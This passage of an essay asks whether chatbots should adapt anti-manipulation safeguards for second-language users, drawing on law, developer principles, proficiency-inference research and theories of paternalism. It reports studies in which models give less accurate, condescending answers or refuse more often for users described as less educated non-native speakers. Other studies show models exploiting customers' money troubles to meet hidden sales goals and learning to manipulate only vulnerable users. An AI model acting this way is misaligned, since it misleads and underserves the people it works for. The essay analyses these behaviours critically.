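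These American rules depend on the language of the transaction, so the business doesn't have to judge anyone's English. A bilingual lawyer who negotiates a loan in Spanish gets the same translation as someone who speaks no English. The same idea would be easy to apply to chatbots. A chatbot should disclose the price and the sponsor in the same language it uses to recommend something. This would prevent it from making a sales pitch in Vietnamese and then giving the terms in English.

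This approach misses people who use English but aren't fluent in it. If the man asks about loans in B1 English and the chatbot answers in English, a disclosure in English satisfies the rule even if he can't understand it. He could get the disclosure in his own language by switching to it, but he may not know that. California's list also covers only the five languages most widely spoken in Californian homes after English, which leaves out speakers of Polish, Hindi and many other languages. A company whose chatbot can already hold a conversation in Polish has less excuse for stopping at five, though a mistake in translating a contract could be costly.

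### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models bars even white lies and limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A chatbot that mentioned fees vaguely to make a loan sound cheap would fail that test whatever the user's first language.

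Businesses that build products on Claude can't override some of these protections. A business can restrict what Claude talks about, but it can't have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or have Claude use false urgency against a user's interests. These limits matter for advertising because, in Wu and colleagues' payday-loan test, the pressure to promote the lenders came from the business's instructions.

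OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has similar rules. The December 2025 version prohibits models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, and it counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Models also may not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These rules would cover a model that left out the cost of a loan to benefit its maker. They apply less clearly when another business writes the instructions.

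Google's framework has a narrower purpose. According to King, the company has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. A chatbot that plays down loan fees would be far below that threshold, even if many second-language users believed it.

None of the three documents sets a separate standard for adults with limited proficiency. Their rules on manipulation are meant to protect everyone, which is reasonable, but models may not follow them. In the payday-loan tests, models from companies with fairly similar written principles behaved very differently.

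### Children as the existing case of adaptation

Rules and developers already adapt to one group of users, children. European consumer law bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, but allows the same appeal to adults. Under the guidelines on Article 50, notices for children should be short, engaging and spread over time. Anthropic tells Claude to treat users as adults unless there are signs otherwise, to adjust if it seems to be talking to a minor, and not to infer age from weak evidence. Since December 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included principles for users under 18 that put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals.

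Current rules adapt to children by giving them the same information in a simpler notice they can use, and by banning messages that urge them to buy, even though adults still receive such messages.

Children get these protections for a reason that doesn't apply to adults reading in a second language. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices refer to children's developing minds, which limit their ability to judge persuasive content and the intentions behind it. A child would have this problem in any language. A Polish ten-year-old shouldn't take out a payday loan even after reading the terms in Polish, whereas an adult Pole who struggled with the English terms could read the Polish ones and decide as well as anyone else. The adult needs terms he can read, and his difficulty with English is no reason to withhold the offer.

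Age is also easier to write into a rule. Everyone turns 18 on a known date, and the law already attaches many rights to that age. English proficiency has no such threshold, and it changes with practice and varies by task. An engineer may read technical English easily but not understand a loan agreement. Children also usually have a parent who can consent for them or lift a restriction, but nobody has that authority over an adult who is learning English.

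Rules for children therefore apply to adults mainly in the form a disclosure should take, with short sentences, familiar words, and reminders at the point where they matter. Restrictions on offers to adults need a different justification, such as the danger of the product. A rule against promoting payday loans to people in financial trouble would protect the man without comparing him to a child, which many adults would find insulting.

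### One ban, tests in many languages

A ban on manipulation can be the same for everyone. False urgency is as wrong in Tamil as in English, and users shouldn't have to prove poor comprehension to be protected from it. But a developer that tests its model only in English, on native speakers, won't know whether the model manipulates people in other languages or people who speak English as a second language.

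Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that such tests can look for. Process harm is an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, which they treat as wrong even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person's new belief or choice is against their interests. They measured process harm by counting cues, and outcome harm by changes in people's views and actions. They point out that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes, since it requires significant harm, and that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. Pre-release tests can therefore only approximate what the law prohibits.

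Counting cues is easier to extend to other languages than measuring outcomes, because a developer can run simulated conversations in each one. Someone would still have to check that the automated judge detects false urgency as well in Tamil as in English. Measuring outcomes requires human participants, and the differences that Akbulut and colleagues found between countries suggest that results from Britain can't substitute for results from India. Their nine studies had about 1,120 participants each. At that size, one study on each of three subjects in all 24 official EU languages would take 72 studies and roughly 81,000 people.

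In the same research, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it changed minds, so the model could still be unusually persuasive in a language where it uses few cues. A developer that tried to save money by counting cues in every language and running human tests only where the counts were high could miss this. It would be safer to choose some of the human tests by how many people use the model in a language and how much they could lose, starting with money and health.

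Testing in each language would still miss second-language users if each test recruited only native speakers. Trials in Polish with Poles and in English with Americans could both go well without showing what happens when a Pole with B1 English asks a chatbot in English for help with the rent. The English tests, at least, should include a large group of second-language users and report their results separately. That would take a few hundred extra participants per study, and the finished product wouldn't need to identify anyone's proficiency.

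## Reaching the right users

A developer can test its model on second-language users without knowing which of its customers are second-language users. Adjusting answers for those customers is harder, because the adjustment has to reach them. The developer could wait for users to ask for the safeguard, infer their proficiency from what they write, or give the safeguard to everyone. The fourth premise depends on asking or inference working well, because adapting has to work better than giving everyone the safeguard.

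### Waiting for users to ask

A settings menu could offer plainer wording, or a user could type "Use short sentences and tell me every cost." Users would then get an adjustment only if they chose it, and no one would have to guess how good their English is.

But people only ask for help with problems they have noticed. The man who is short of rent won't ask for a clearer answer if he already thinks the fees are small. Feeling unsure might prompt him to ask, but Białek and colleagues' work suggests that this feeling is a weaker sign of error when people are using a foreign language. The users who do ask may mostly be cautious people who would have checked the fees anyway.

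### Guessing proficiency from writing

A system could look for errors ("I am agree"), a narrow vocabulary, a switch into Polish for a missing word, or a remark such as "I moved here in March". It could also look at what a person gets right. *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that detects which grammatical constructions learners attempt and whether they succeed. Successful attempts were especially good predictors of writing proficiency. Someone who writes "If I had known about the fees, I wouldn't have applied" has shown more grammatical ability than someone who writes three short, correct sentences. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) points out that a lack of errors isn't reliable evidence of competence. Learners can avoid errors by avoiding difficult constructions.

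Models are very good at a related task, identifying a learner's first language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, gave a model a line stating that the writer's first language was, say, Turkish, and measured how probable the model then found the writer's text. They repeated this for each candidate language and chose the one with the highest score:

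score(language) = Σ log p(next piece of text | stated language, text so far)

The method correctly identified the writer's first language, out of nine, for 96.0% of essays from an English exam and 92.0% of a second set of learners' texts. It was right for 84.1% of speech transcripts when there were six languages to choose from. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the text, often most steeply between 50 and 150 words, and many questions to a chatbot are shorter than that. The researchers also knew that every writer was a learner, so the results don't show how well the method separates learners from native speakers. Knowing someone's first language also doesn't reveal their level of English, since a native Turkish speaker could be at B1 or C2.

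Results for proficiency itself are mixed. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a specially trained model always placed German texts at the right level or the one next to it, so it could still have mistaken B1 for B2. When Zhou and colleagues had a recent Google model rate 656 learners' texts without special training, its ratings correlated with the writers' levels at only 0.47.

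Many users also polish their writing with AI. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested models on research abstracts by native and non-native writers of English. One specially trained model identified the writers' language group for 73% of papers published up to 2015, but only 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Rewriting the abstracts with AI further weakened the signs of the writers' language group. Models without special training often just answered "American English". A B1 user who has a translation tool write the question could pass for a fluent reader and miss the adjustment.

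A classifier could also mistake native speakers for learners if they type in a hurry, have dyslexia or use a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models tended to continue text in Standard American English even when the user was writing in African American English. A classifier built on such models might treat features of a dialect as a learner's errors.

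### How many of the right people a classifier would reach

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, 200 of whom have limited proficiency. A classifier catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800. It flags 180 + 80 = 260 people, so 31% of its flags are wrong, and it misses 20 of the 200. If only 50 of the 1,000 users had limited proficiency, the same classifier would flag 45 of them and 95 others, and 68% of its flags would be wrong.

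Limited proficiency is only a rough sign that someone is bad at spotting deception. Suppose half of the users with limited proficiency would miss a misleading omission, and so would a quarter of the rest. Then 300 of the 1,000 users need help, and 200 of those are proficient. The classifier would flag 260 users, including about 110 of the 300 who need help. A perfect test of proficiency would reach only 100 of them, because the other 200 are proficient.

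Inference works better if the gap between the groups is wider. If 80% of users with limited proficiency and 10% of the others would miss the omission, the classifier would reach 152 of the 240 people who need help. Nobody has measured the real rates, but 10% looks too low for proficient users, since most of the English speakers in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment never flagged any of the chatbot's tactics.

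A developer would also need a way to correct wrong guesses. OpenAI already has this problem with age. Its *Building towards age prediction* says that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and that the company will treat users as under 18 when in doubt. Adults can prove their age, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this may require an official ID or a selfie video. Reading ability has no equivalent of a birth date, and it would be unreasonable to ask users wrongly flagged as weak readers for a language certificate. If the adjustment only changed the wording, a button to turn it off would be enough.

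### What models did when told who was asking

Wrongly flagging a user as having fewer linguistic cues to deception could do harm, because some models have adjusted to such users by giving them worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before each of 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country, while the questions stayed the same. The paper appeared in January 2026, but they first posted it in June 2024, and the three models they tested date from that year.

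On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users described as non-native speakers than when there was no biography. On SciQ, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also did worse for these users, though the statistical evidence was weaker, and GPT-4 showed no reliable drop. MIT News' *Study* overstates this by reporting significant drops for every model on both tests. Accuracy fell most for users described as both non-native speakers and less educated.

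A separate comparison used closely matched biographies of people from the United States and Iran. These were the percentages of SciQ questions answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

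Claude's score fell sharply only when the user was both Iranian and less educated. Llama did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so any biography may have distracted it. The wording of the biographies also mattered. With another set, Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranians, 84% for less educated Chinese users and 92% for less educated Americans, and GPT-4 lost two or three points for all three groups. Foreign origin didn't always lower scores, since Claude did slightly better on TruthfulQA for highly educated Chinese users than with no biography.

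Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. It refused less educated Americans and educated foreigners at about the normal rate, and the other two models showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude withheld answers about topics including nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

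In some refusals, Claude told the user that it didn't want to guess and possibly mislead them, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings may reward this kind of caution. If so, a safeguard against misleading people adapted to the user and left them worse informed.

### What a biography can stand in for

A biography is a fair stand-in for information that a chatbot has stored about a user, or for a user who begins with "My English is poor", but not for the way someone writes, because the questions were in standard English. GPT-4 wrote most of the proficiency biographies. For non-native speakers, the researchers asked it for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated" who also "speaks poor English", which invites caricature. The country comparison used some real biographies of PhD students, and the researchers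 saw no systematic difference between real and invented ones.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, show that treating a user's stated identity and dialect as interchangeable can be misleading. Two open-weight models refused to answer more often when users stated an identity, but less often when instructions were in a matching dialect. A model that refuses dialect speakers less often may still be biased against them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that most of the ten models it tested linked speakers of African American English with more negative traits.

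Tests with learner English are closer to the question here. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used a program to rewrite test questions as beginners with eight different first languages might write them. GPT-5.2's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language. Part of that fall may come from the rewriting, which can remove details that anyone would need to answer the question.

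Zhou and colleagues found smaller effects in their 34 models. They rated several aspects of each prompt's fluency on a four-point scale, and a one-point drop in one aspect went with a loss of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's quality, out of five. The models mirrored a prompt's limited vocabulary and weak organisation, but not its spelling mistakes. The simpler words might suit a B1 reader, but the weak organisation wouldn't. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that spelling errors in translation requests did the most harm, while phrasing typical of second-language writers made no significant difference.

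*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a replication on later models, though it described users by traits such as reading level and credulity instead of English proficiency. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 31% of biomedical questions correctly for users with the lowest reading level and 41% for those with the highest. For the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 51% and 52%. But a gap remained on a test of obscure facts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.5% with no user description to 14.5% for users described as credulous and 16.0% for those described as sceptical.

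Those models are also old now, and no known study has repeated the biography test on the leading models of late 2026. For now, users who want a plainer answer should probably describe the answer they want instead of themselves. For example, "Use short sentences and give the yearly cost" includes no personal details that could lead a model to treat the science question as too hard for them.

### A list of people who are easy to mislead

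Recent models can also exploit what users reveal about themselves. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a sales goal in a business's instructions, which the customer never sees. In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the goal, one model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the same model told the customer to take it, "considering how tight things are".

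Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the option they were told to sell. To measure this, the researchers compared each message with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", and subtracted any difference that existed without a sales goal. Money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points in the nine open-weight models and by 21.6 points in the newest Gemini model. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the sales goal, so developers can evidently prevent this exploitation.

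The study didn't vary proficiency, and no customers read the replies. The message closest to an admission of poor English was "I don't really understand how these things work." The open-weight models exploited it slightly less than a claim to understand these things well. So there is no evidence yet that models single out weak readers. A customer who needs rent money is at greater risk from mentioning the rent than from making grammatical mistakes.

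A stored proficiency label could change that, because a business's chatbot could use it at the start of every conversation to identify users who might miss a vague warning about fees. Withholding the label wouldn't fully protect these users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training in which only 2% of users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from context and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. But with a label, a manipulator wouldn't need to learn to recognise vulnerable users, and the label would be easy to pass on to an advertiser.

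Users can do little to stop a system from making such guesses. Models can infer age, location and income from ordinary text. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing explicit details, such as names and cities, offer little protection against inferences from indirect clues. A guess about someone's first language may also reveal where their family comes from.

People don't necessarily mind a chatbot making inferences about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations, and the users were more curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference was wrong or when they didn't want the system to use it, and they were much less willing to share the inferences with advertisers than with the company running the chatbot. Eighteen people can't represent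 second-language users in general, but their preferences suggest sensible limits. A chatbot could make its guess within one conversation, let the user correct it, keep it from advertisers and delete it afterwards.

### Giving everyone the safeguard

A universal default avoids these problems because the system doesn't have to guess which users need the safeguards, so there is no label to get wrong, store or sell. It also helps first-language users who are tired, in a hurry or new to borrowing.

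To compare the three routes in the invented example, suppose also that 20% of the people who need help would ask for it, as would 5% of those who don't need it.

| Route | Reached, of 300 who need help | Reached, of 700 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask | 60 | 35 |
| Classifier infers | 110 | 150 |
| Everyone gets it | 300 | 700 |

The main drawback of the universal default is that it takes up the time of the 700 people who don't need the safeguard. If the safeguard is one sentence stating the loan's price, and it takes four seconds to read, they lose about 47 minutes in total. The classifier shows the sentence to only 150 of them, who lose 10 minutes in total. The universal default also reaches 190 more people who do need the sentence, and reaching each of them takes about 12 more seconds of other readers' time. That is worthwhile if it prevents even a few bad loans. A safeguard that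 added a page of explanation would be much harder to justify.

This assumes that people read the sentence. They may soon stop reading a line that appears under every answer, and a general warning could also make them doubt honest answers. A price that appears only when the chatbot recommends a loan is harder to ignore, because it gives people new information about the decision they are making. The default should therefore apply to all users, but only on some topics.

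Plain answers don't have to be longer, either. The loan answer at the start had 39 words, and this plainer version, with invented prices, has 31: "A short-term loan would cover your rent, but it is expensive. Borrowing $300 for a month costs about $90 here. This lender pays us. Ask your landlord for more time first." A fluent reader loses nothing, and anyone who wants more detail can ask for it.

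A default can also stop a model from treating users differently by accident. Akpinar and colleagues tried giving the model the same short instruction for every user, which was to be an objective question-answering assistant. On the obscure facts, an irrelevant description of the user changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. But the losses for credulous and sceptical users occurred even with the instruction in place.

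Inferring what a user needs is most useful when the help can't be the same for everyone. A chatbot can show everyone a button for changing the language, but it can't give every answer in Polish, Tamil and Vietnamese at once. If a user types a Polish word in the middle of an English question, the chatbot could ask, in Polish, whether they would like the answer in Polish. Some people may still resent the suggestion that they need help, but they can dismiss a wrong guess with one tap. If the chatbot hid loan offers from people it took for weak readers, those it had misjudged might never find out.

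## Is adapting paternalistic?

A chatbot could adapt to a Polish speaker with weak English by hiding a loan offer from him or by showing him the loan's price in Polish. Many people would object only to hiding the offer, and they would probably call it paternalistic. Philosophers disagree about what paternalism is, and some of the safeguards a chatbot could use are paternalistic under some definitions but not others.

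### What counts as paternalism

The oldest account of paternalism is about liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and never just for the adult's own good. In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defined the term roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, interests or values. His examples include helmet laws, bans on gambling and legal limits on interest rates.

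The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, which Dworkin also wrote, sets three conditions for an act or omission to be paternalistic. It must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, the person must not have consented, and the only reason for it must be a belief that it will benefit them. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information the person has a right to. The interference can be paternalistic even if the person doesn't know about it, since people can't consent to something they are unaware of.

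Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. A chatbot may have far more information about payday loans than the man who is short of rent, but it has none about why he would rather pay $90 than ask his landlord for a favour. The second argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is unwise. Dworkin thinks the first argument supports only a fairly weak presumption against paternalism, because people do misjudge their own interests.

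On the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account, a paternalist substitutes their own judgment or action for someone else's, in a matter that is the other person's to control, because they think their own is better. They needn't be acting for the other person's good. Someone who secretly rewrites a friend's wedding speech for the guests' sake is paternalistic on Shiffrin's account but not on Dworkin's.

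Jonathan Quong thinks the core of paternalism is a negative judgment about someone's capacity to advance their own interests, which is insulting because it treats an equal as an inferior. But the judgment has to be about how well the person would decide if they had the relevant information. Telling someone a price they don't know doesn't imply that they run their life badly.

### The man on the bridge

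Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

In the encyclopedia's version, the bystander can't warn the man because the man speaks only Japanese. This illustrates the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the man back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he does, the soft paternalist would let him cross, even if he wanted to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew about the bridge.

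The bystander has to use force only because they can't say "the bridge is broken" in Japanese. A chatbot can usually give its warning in a language the user understands, so for second-language users, soft paternalism supports translation much better than it supports restraint.

Soft paternalism could still permit a lot of interference. Begon lists Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*. The person must not be coerced, ignorant of relevant facts, emotionally disturbed, reasoning badly or choosing without careful thought. Few decisions fully meet all of these conditions. A worried man who borrows tonight without knowing the price of the loan fails several of them, but so do many borrowers who grew up speaking English.

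### Four ways of adapting

Suppose the man has B1 English. The chatbot could add a line in Polish, his first language, saying that the lender pays for the recommendation. It could replace "some fees can apply" with "I don't know what this lender charges. Ask for the yearly cost before you apply", although he never asked for plainer wording. Or it could make him wait an hour before it opens the lender's application page.

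The chatbot could also withhold an argument for borrowing. Suppose the loan would cost $90 and his landlord charges $120 for late rent, so borrowing would save him $30. The chatbot leaves this out to keep him from taking it as a general endorsement of payday loans.

| Safeguard | Interferes with his liberty or autonomy (Dworkin) | Replaces his judgment (Shiffrin) | Reflects a low opinion of his abilities (Quong) |
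|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in Polish | No | No | No |
| Plainer hedge | No | No | Depends on the reason |
| One-hour pause | Yes, mildly | Yes | Probably |
| Withheld argument | Yes, if he has a right to hear it | Yes | Yes |

The disclosure in Polish isn't paternalistic under any of these accounts, because it gives the man a fact and leaves the decision to him. Mill similarly thought the law could require warning labels on poisons, since a buyer can't wish not to know that a product is poisonous. The man might prefer to practise his English, but the chatbot can show the disclosure in both languages.

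The plainer hedge takes no decision away from him either, because how the chatbot expresses its own uncertainty isn't his to control. On Quong's account, though, the reason for the hedge matters. It is paternalistic if the reason is that people like him can't be trusted with money, but not if the reason is that a B1 reader learns less from "some fees" than a fluent reader does. A chatbot may have no opinion of anybody, so anyone applying this account has to ask why the developer wrote the rule. Regulators would find that hard, because they can compare sentences more easily than motives.

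The hour's pause interferes with him on all of these accounts, though only mildly unless the late fee is due at midnight. He may also be able to reach the lender's website without the chatbot. A soft paternalist could defend a pause that ended once the user understood the price. Making him wait out the hour after that would be hard paternalism, like holding on to the man at the bridge after he has heard the warning.

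Consent can make even a long pause acceptable. Dworkin uses the example of Odysseus, who knows the Sirens' song will tempt him, so he orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. A user who knows he borrows money when he panics could likewise tell the chatbot to make him wait a day before borrowing. Without such a request, the chatbot can only guess what he would have agreed to.

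Withholding the argument is the hardest case to defend. Under Dworkin's conditions, it counts as interference only if the man has a right to the information, which is open to dispute. *Internal and External Paternalism* avoids that dispute by defining paternalism to include interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty. Shiffrin's account applies most directly, because the chatbot has weighed the argument on his behalf. Soft paternalism doesn't excuse the omission, because leaving out a relevant fact makes his choice less informed and therefore less voluntary. He also can't object, since he doesn't know that anything is missing.

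The chatbot could protect him from the misunderstanding by saying, "This loan costs $90. Your landlord's late fee is $120. If you can't repay the loan on time, it may cost more than the late fee." This gives him more to read, but it lets him compare the two himself.

### Nudges

Even the disclosure might be paternalistic in a broader sense of the word. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards better choices through "nudges" that don't forbid any options or significantly change incentives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein counts warnings, default rules, simpler government forms and the disclosure of a bank card's interest rate as nudges.

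If telling people an interest rate is paternalistic, then calling a safeguard paternalistic is a weak objection. But it is still useful to distinguish nudging from informing. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes nudging as guided by a substantive view of what the right choices are. A developer who disapproves of payday loans and makes the chatbot list the loan last is acting on such a view. Stating the price in Polish doesn't require one, and the man may borrow more confidently once he knows the cost.

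Correcting people's facts also differs from correcting their values. In Dworkin's terminology, a weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes when the ends themselves seem mistaken. If the man thinks the loan costs $9, the chatbot can correct him. If he knows it costs $90 and would still rather borrow than ask his landlord for more time, there is no factual error to correct. The chatbot can mention the landlord once, but pressing the point would mean deciding for him how much his pride should matter.

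Some researchers want AI to take on more of this role. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes systems that help people flourish. It asks when such a system may resist what users say they want, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. A chatbot can make its answers easier to understand without settling these difficult questions.

### Whether the premises are insulting

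The claim that some groups are worse at recognising deception can sound insulting. An engineer who negotiates contracts in Polish could reasonably resent a chatbot that treats her as gullible because she makes mistakes in English.

The reply is that the difficulty lies in the language, not the person. Muda and colleagues found that the same bilinguals were worse at telling true news from false in a foreign language than in their own. Similarly, someone who mishears a price over a bad phone line isn't bad with money, and a clearer line solves the problem. This also suggests a way to check a developer's motives. If the chatbot still restricts the engineer after she switches to Polish, the developer had some reason other than her English.

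The reply doesn't cover every case, because some newcomers who had never encountered a payday loan would misjudge one in any language. But they lack local information, not the capacity to use it, so giving them that information isn't insulting on Quong's account.

The second premise, about machines, raises a harder problem. Quong's critics point out that acting on a well-founded judgment of someone's abilities isn't obviously wrong. Begon reports a similar reply, that everyone reasons badly sometimes, so saying so needn't be insulting. These replies work only if the judgment is well founded. No known experiment has compared first- and second-language users facing the same misleading chatbot, so a developer who imposed a pause on second-language users alone would be guessing about them. A developer who provides a disclosure in Polish only has to assume that Polish speakers can read it.

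Begon discusses the view that paternalism is wrong because it acts on distrust, not because of the distrust itself. People often have reason to think a friend is about to make a mistake, but they don't cancel her order or hide her bank card, because they treat the decision as hers. On this view, better studies of second-language users could strengthen the case for explaining things to them but not for deciding for them.

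### Treating people as members of a group

One objection to the fourth premise, that developers can reach the right users, is that adapting treats individuals by group averages. Mill warned that interference has to rely on general presumptions, which even if right "are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases". In the hypothetical example earlier, the classifier wrongly flagged 80 proficient users.

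The errors may affect some groups more than others. Begon warns that a competence threshold can reflect existing mistrust of certain groups, or of people who tend to make certain choices. A developer who already thinks immigrants are easily deceived may set the threshold so that more of them fall below it, then treat the number flagged as confirmation of that belief.

An opt-in safeguard requires no judgment about any user, and a universal default applies the same judgment to everyone, but both can still influence users. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to improve users' well-being, and proposes explicit choice, reversibility and transparency as protection against paternalism. It acknowledges that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people who are free to opt out. For example, a button marked "Simple English for learners" would put off the engineer, but she might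 like one marked "Show costs first".

Users might also want a universal default even if each of them could ask for help, because asking for plain wording reveals something about a user that a business could exploit. Each user might therefore prefer not to ask, although they would all like plainer answers. Dworkin describes a similar problem with working hours, where each employee may gain by working longer but all of them would prefer a limit. He doesn't think a legal limit is paternalistic here, because it gives people something they already want and can't easily get on their own. A default gives users the same kind of benefit without compelling anyone.

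A safeguard can also depend on the situation instead of the person. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how models respond to distressed users, treats vulnerability as arising from context rather than as a stable trait. It looks for signs such as comparisons with other people, a search for confirmation, and a belief that getting some external thing will solve the problem. A native speaker who writes "Everyone else manages, I just need $300, that's fine, right?" shows all three. A chatbot that responded to such messages by stating the loan's cost would help him without needing any information about his English, but it would miss a calm user who misunderstood the fees.

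### Losing information and learning to doubt

The third premise is that an adjusted safeguard would reduce harm without unacceptable drawbacks. One drawback is that simpler answers may leave out information. A chatbot that explains a loan in 31 words can't cover early repayment, credit reporting and what happens if the borrower loses his job. If only second-language users got the short version, they would learn less than everyone else and wouldn't see what had been left out.

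This is a good objection to removing information but a weak one to reordering it, because the chatbot can put the price first, in plain words, and let any user open the rest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should act as fiduciaries, putting the user's interests first as a lawyer or trustee must. Such a chatbot could refuse to take part in illegal or highly unethical acts but still give users information that might harm them, for example about vaping. On that view, even a chatbot that puts the man's interests first should tell him how payday loans work.

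The other harm is that general warnings can make people reject true claims as well as false ones. If a chatbot gave such warnings only to second-language users, they could reject more good advice than other people do. That would restrict them too, even though the chatbot would not remove any options.

Advice can also replace a user's own judgment without any interference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a pattern in which the AI became a moral arbiter of people's spending, dating, careers and gaming. It told them what they "should" and "must" do in conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges. Users kept asking whether their choices were okay and often adopted its judgments as their own standards.

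Dworkin's definition wouldn't count most of this as paternalism, since they had asked for those verdicts. But people who already rely on a chatbot to read their letters might start asking it for verdicts too. A man who asks what a loan agreement says may go on to ask whether he should sign it. The chatbot can answer the first question fully and, for the second, explain what depends on his priorities.

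### Restricting the model instead of the user

A ban on manipulation could be paternalistic towards users even though it restricts only the model and the business behind it. Dworkin uses the term impure paternalism for rules that restrict some people in order to protect others. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. He distinguishes it from a ban on polluting the air, because smoking requires the smoker's cooperation, whereas people can't choose to avoid dirty air.

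Manipulation is more like pollution than smoking because the people it harms haven't consented to the harm. The encyclopedia entry treats smokers as consenting only on the assumption that they have the relevant information. A borrower who believes the fees are trivial because a chatbot made them sound trivial hasn't agreed to the real ones. Banning that kind of influence prevents one party from harming another, which Mill's principle allows. The reply to the charge of paternalism succeeds because the user hasn't consented, not simply because the rule restricts somebody else.

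A ban on promoting payday loans would be impure paternalism if it applied even when the chatbot states the price and the sponsor, because an informed adult might want such a loan and welcome the suggestion. The interest-rate limits on Dworkin's list are paternalistic in the same way. The ban may still be right if such loans are dangerous enough.

Another defence draws on Shiffrin's argument about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call such refusals paternalistic, but she argues that they needn't be, because a court may simply be unwilling to help one party exploit another. A developer could refuse to let its model advertise payday loans for the same reason, without judging whether borrowers can look after themselves. This defence covers what the model promotes, but it wouldn't cover refusing to explain such loans to someone who asks.

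It's also unclear how far the classic objections to paternalism apply to private companies. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and he took no position on whether private parties may act on paternalistic reasons. A user who dislikes one chatbot's pauses can switch to another, whereas nobody can opt out of the criminal law. But switching is harder for people who depend on one product that handles their language well, so companies shouldn't assume users have agreed to everything they put up with.

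### Why ordinary English isn't neutral

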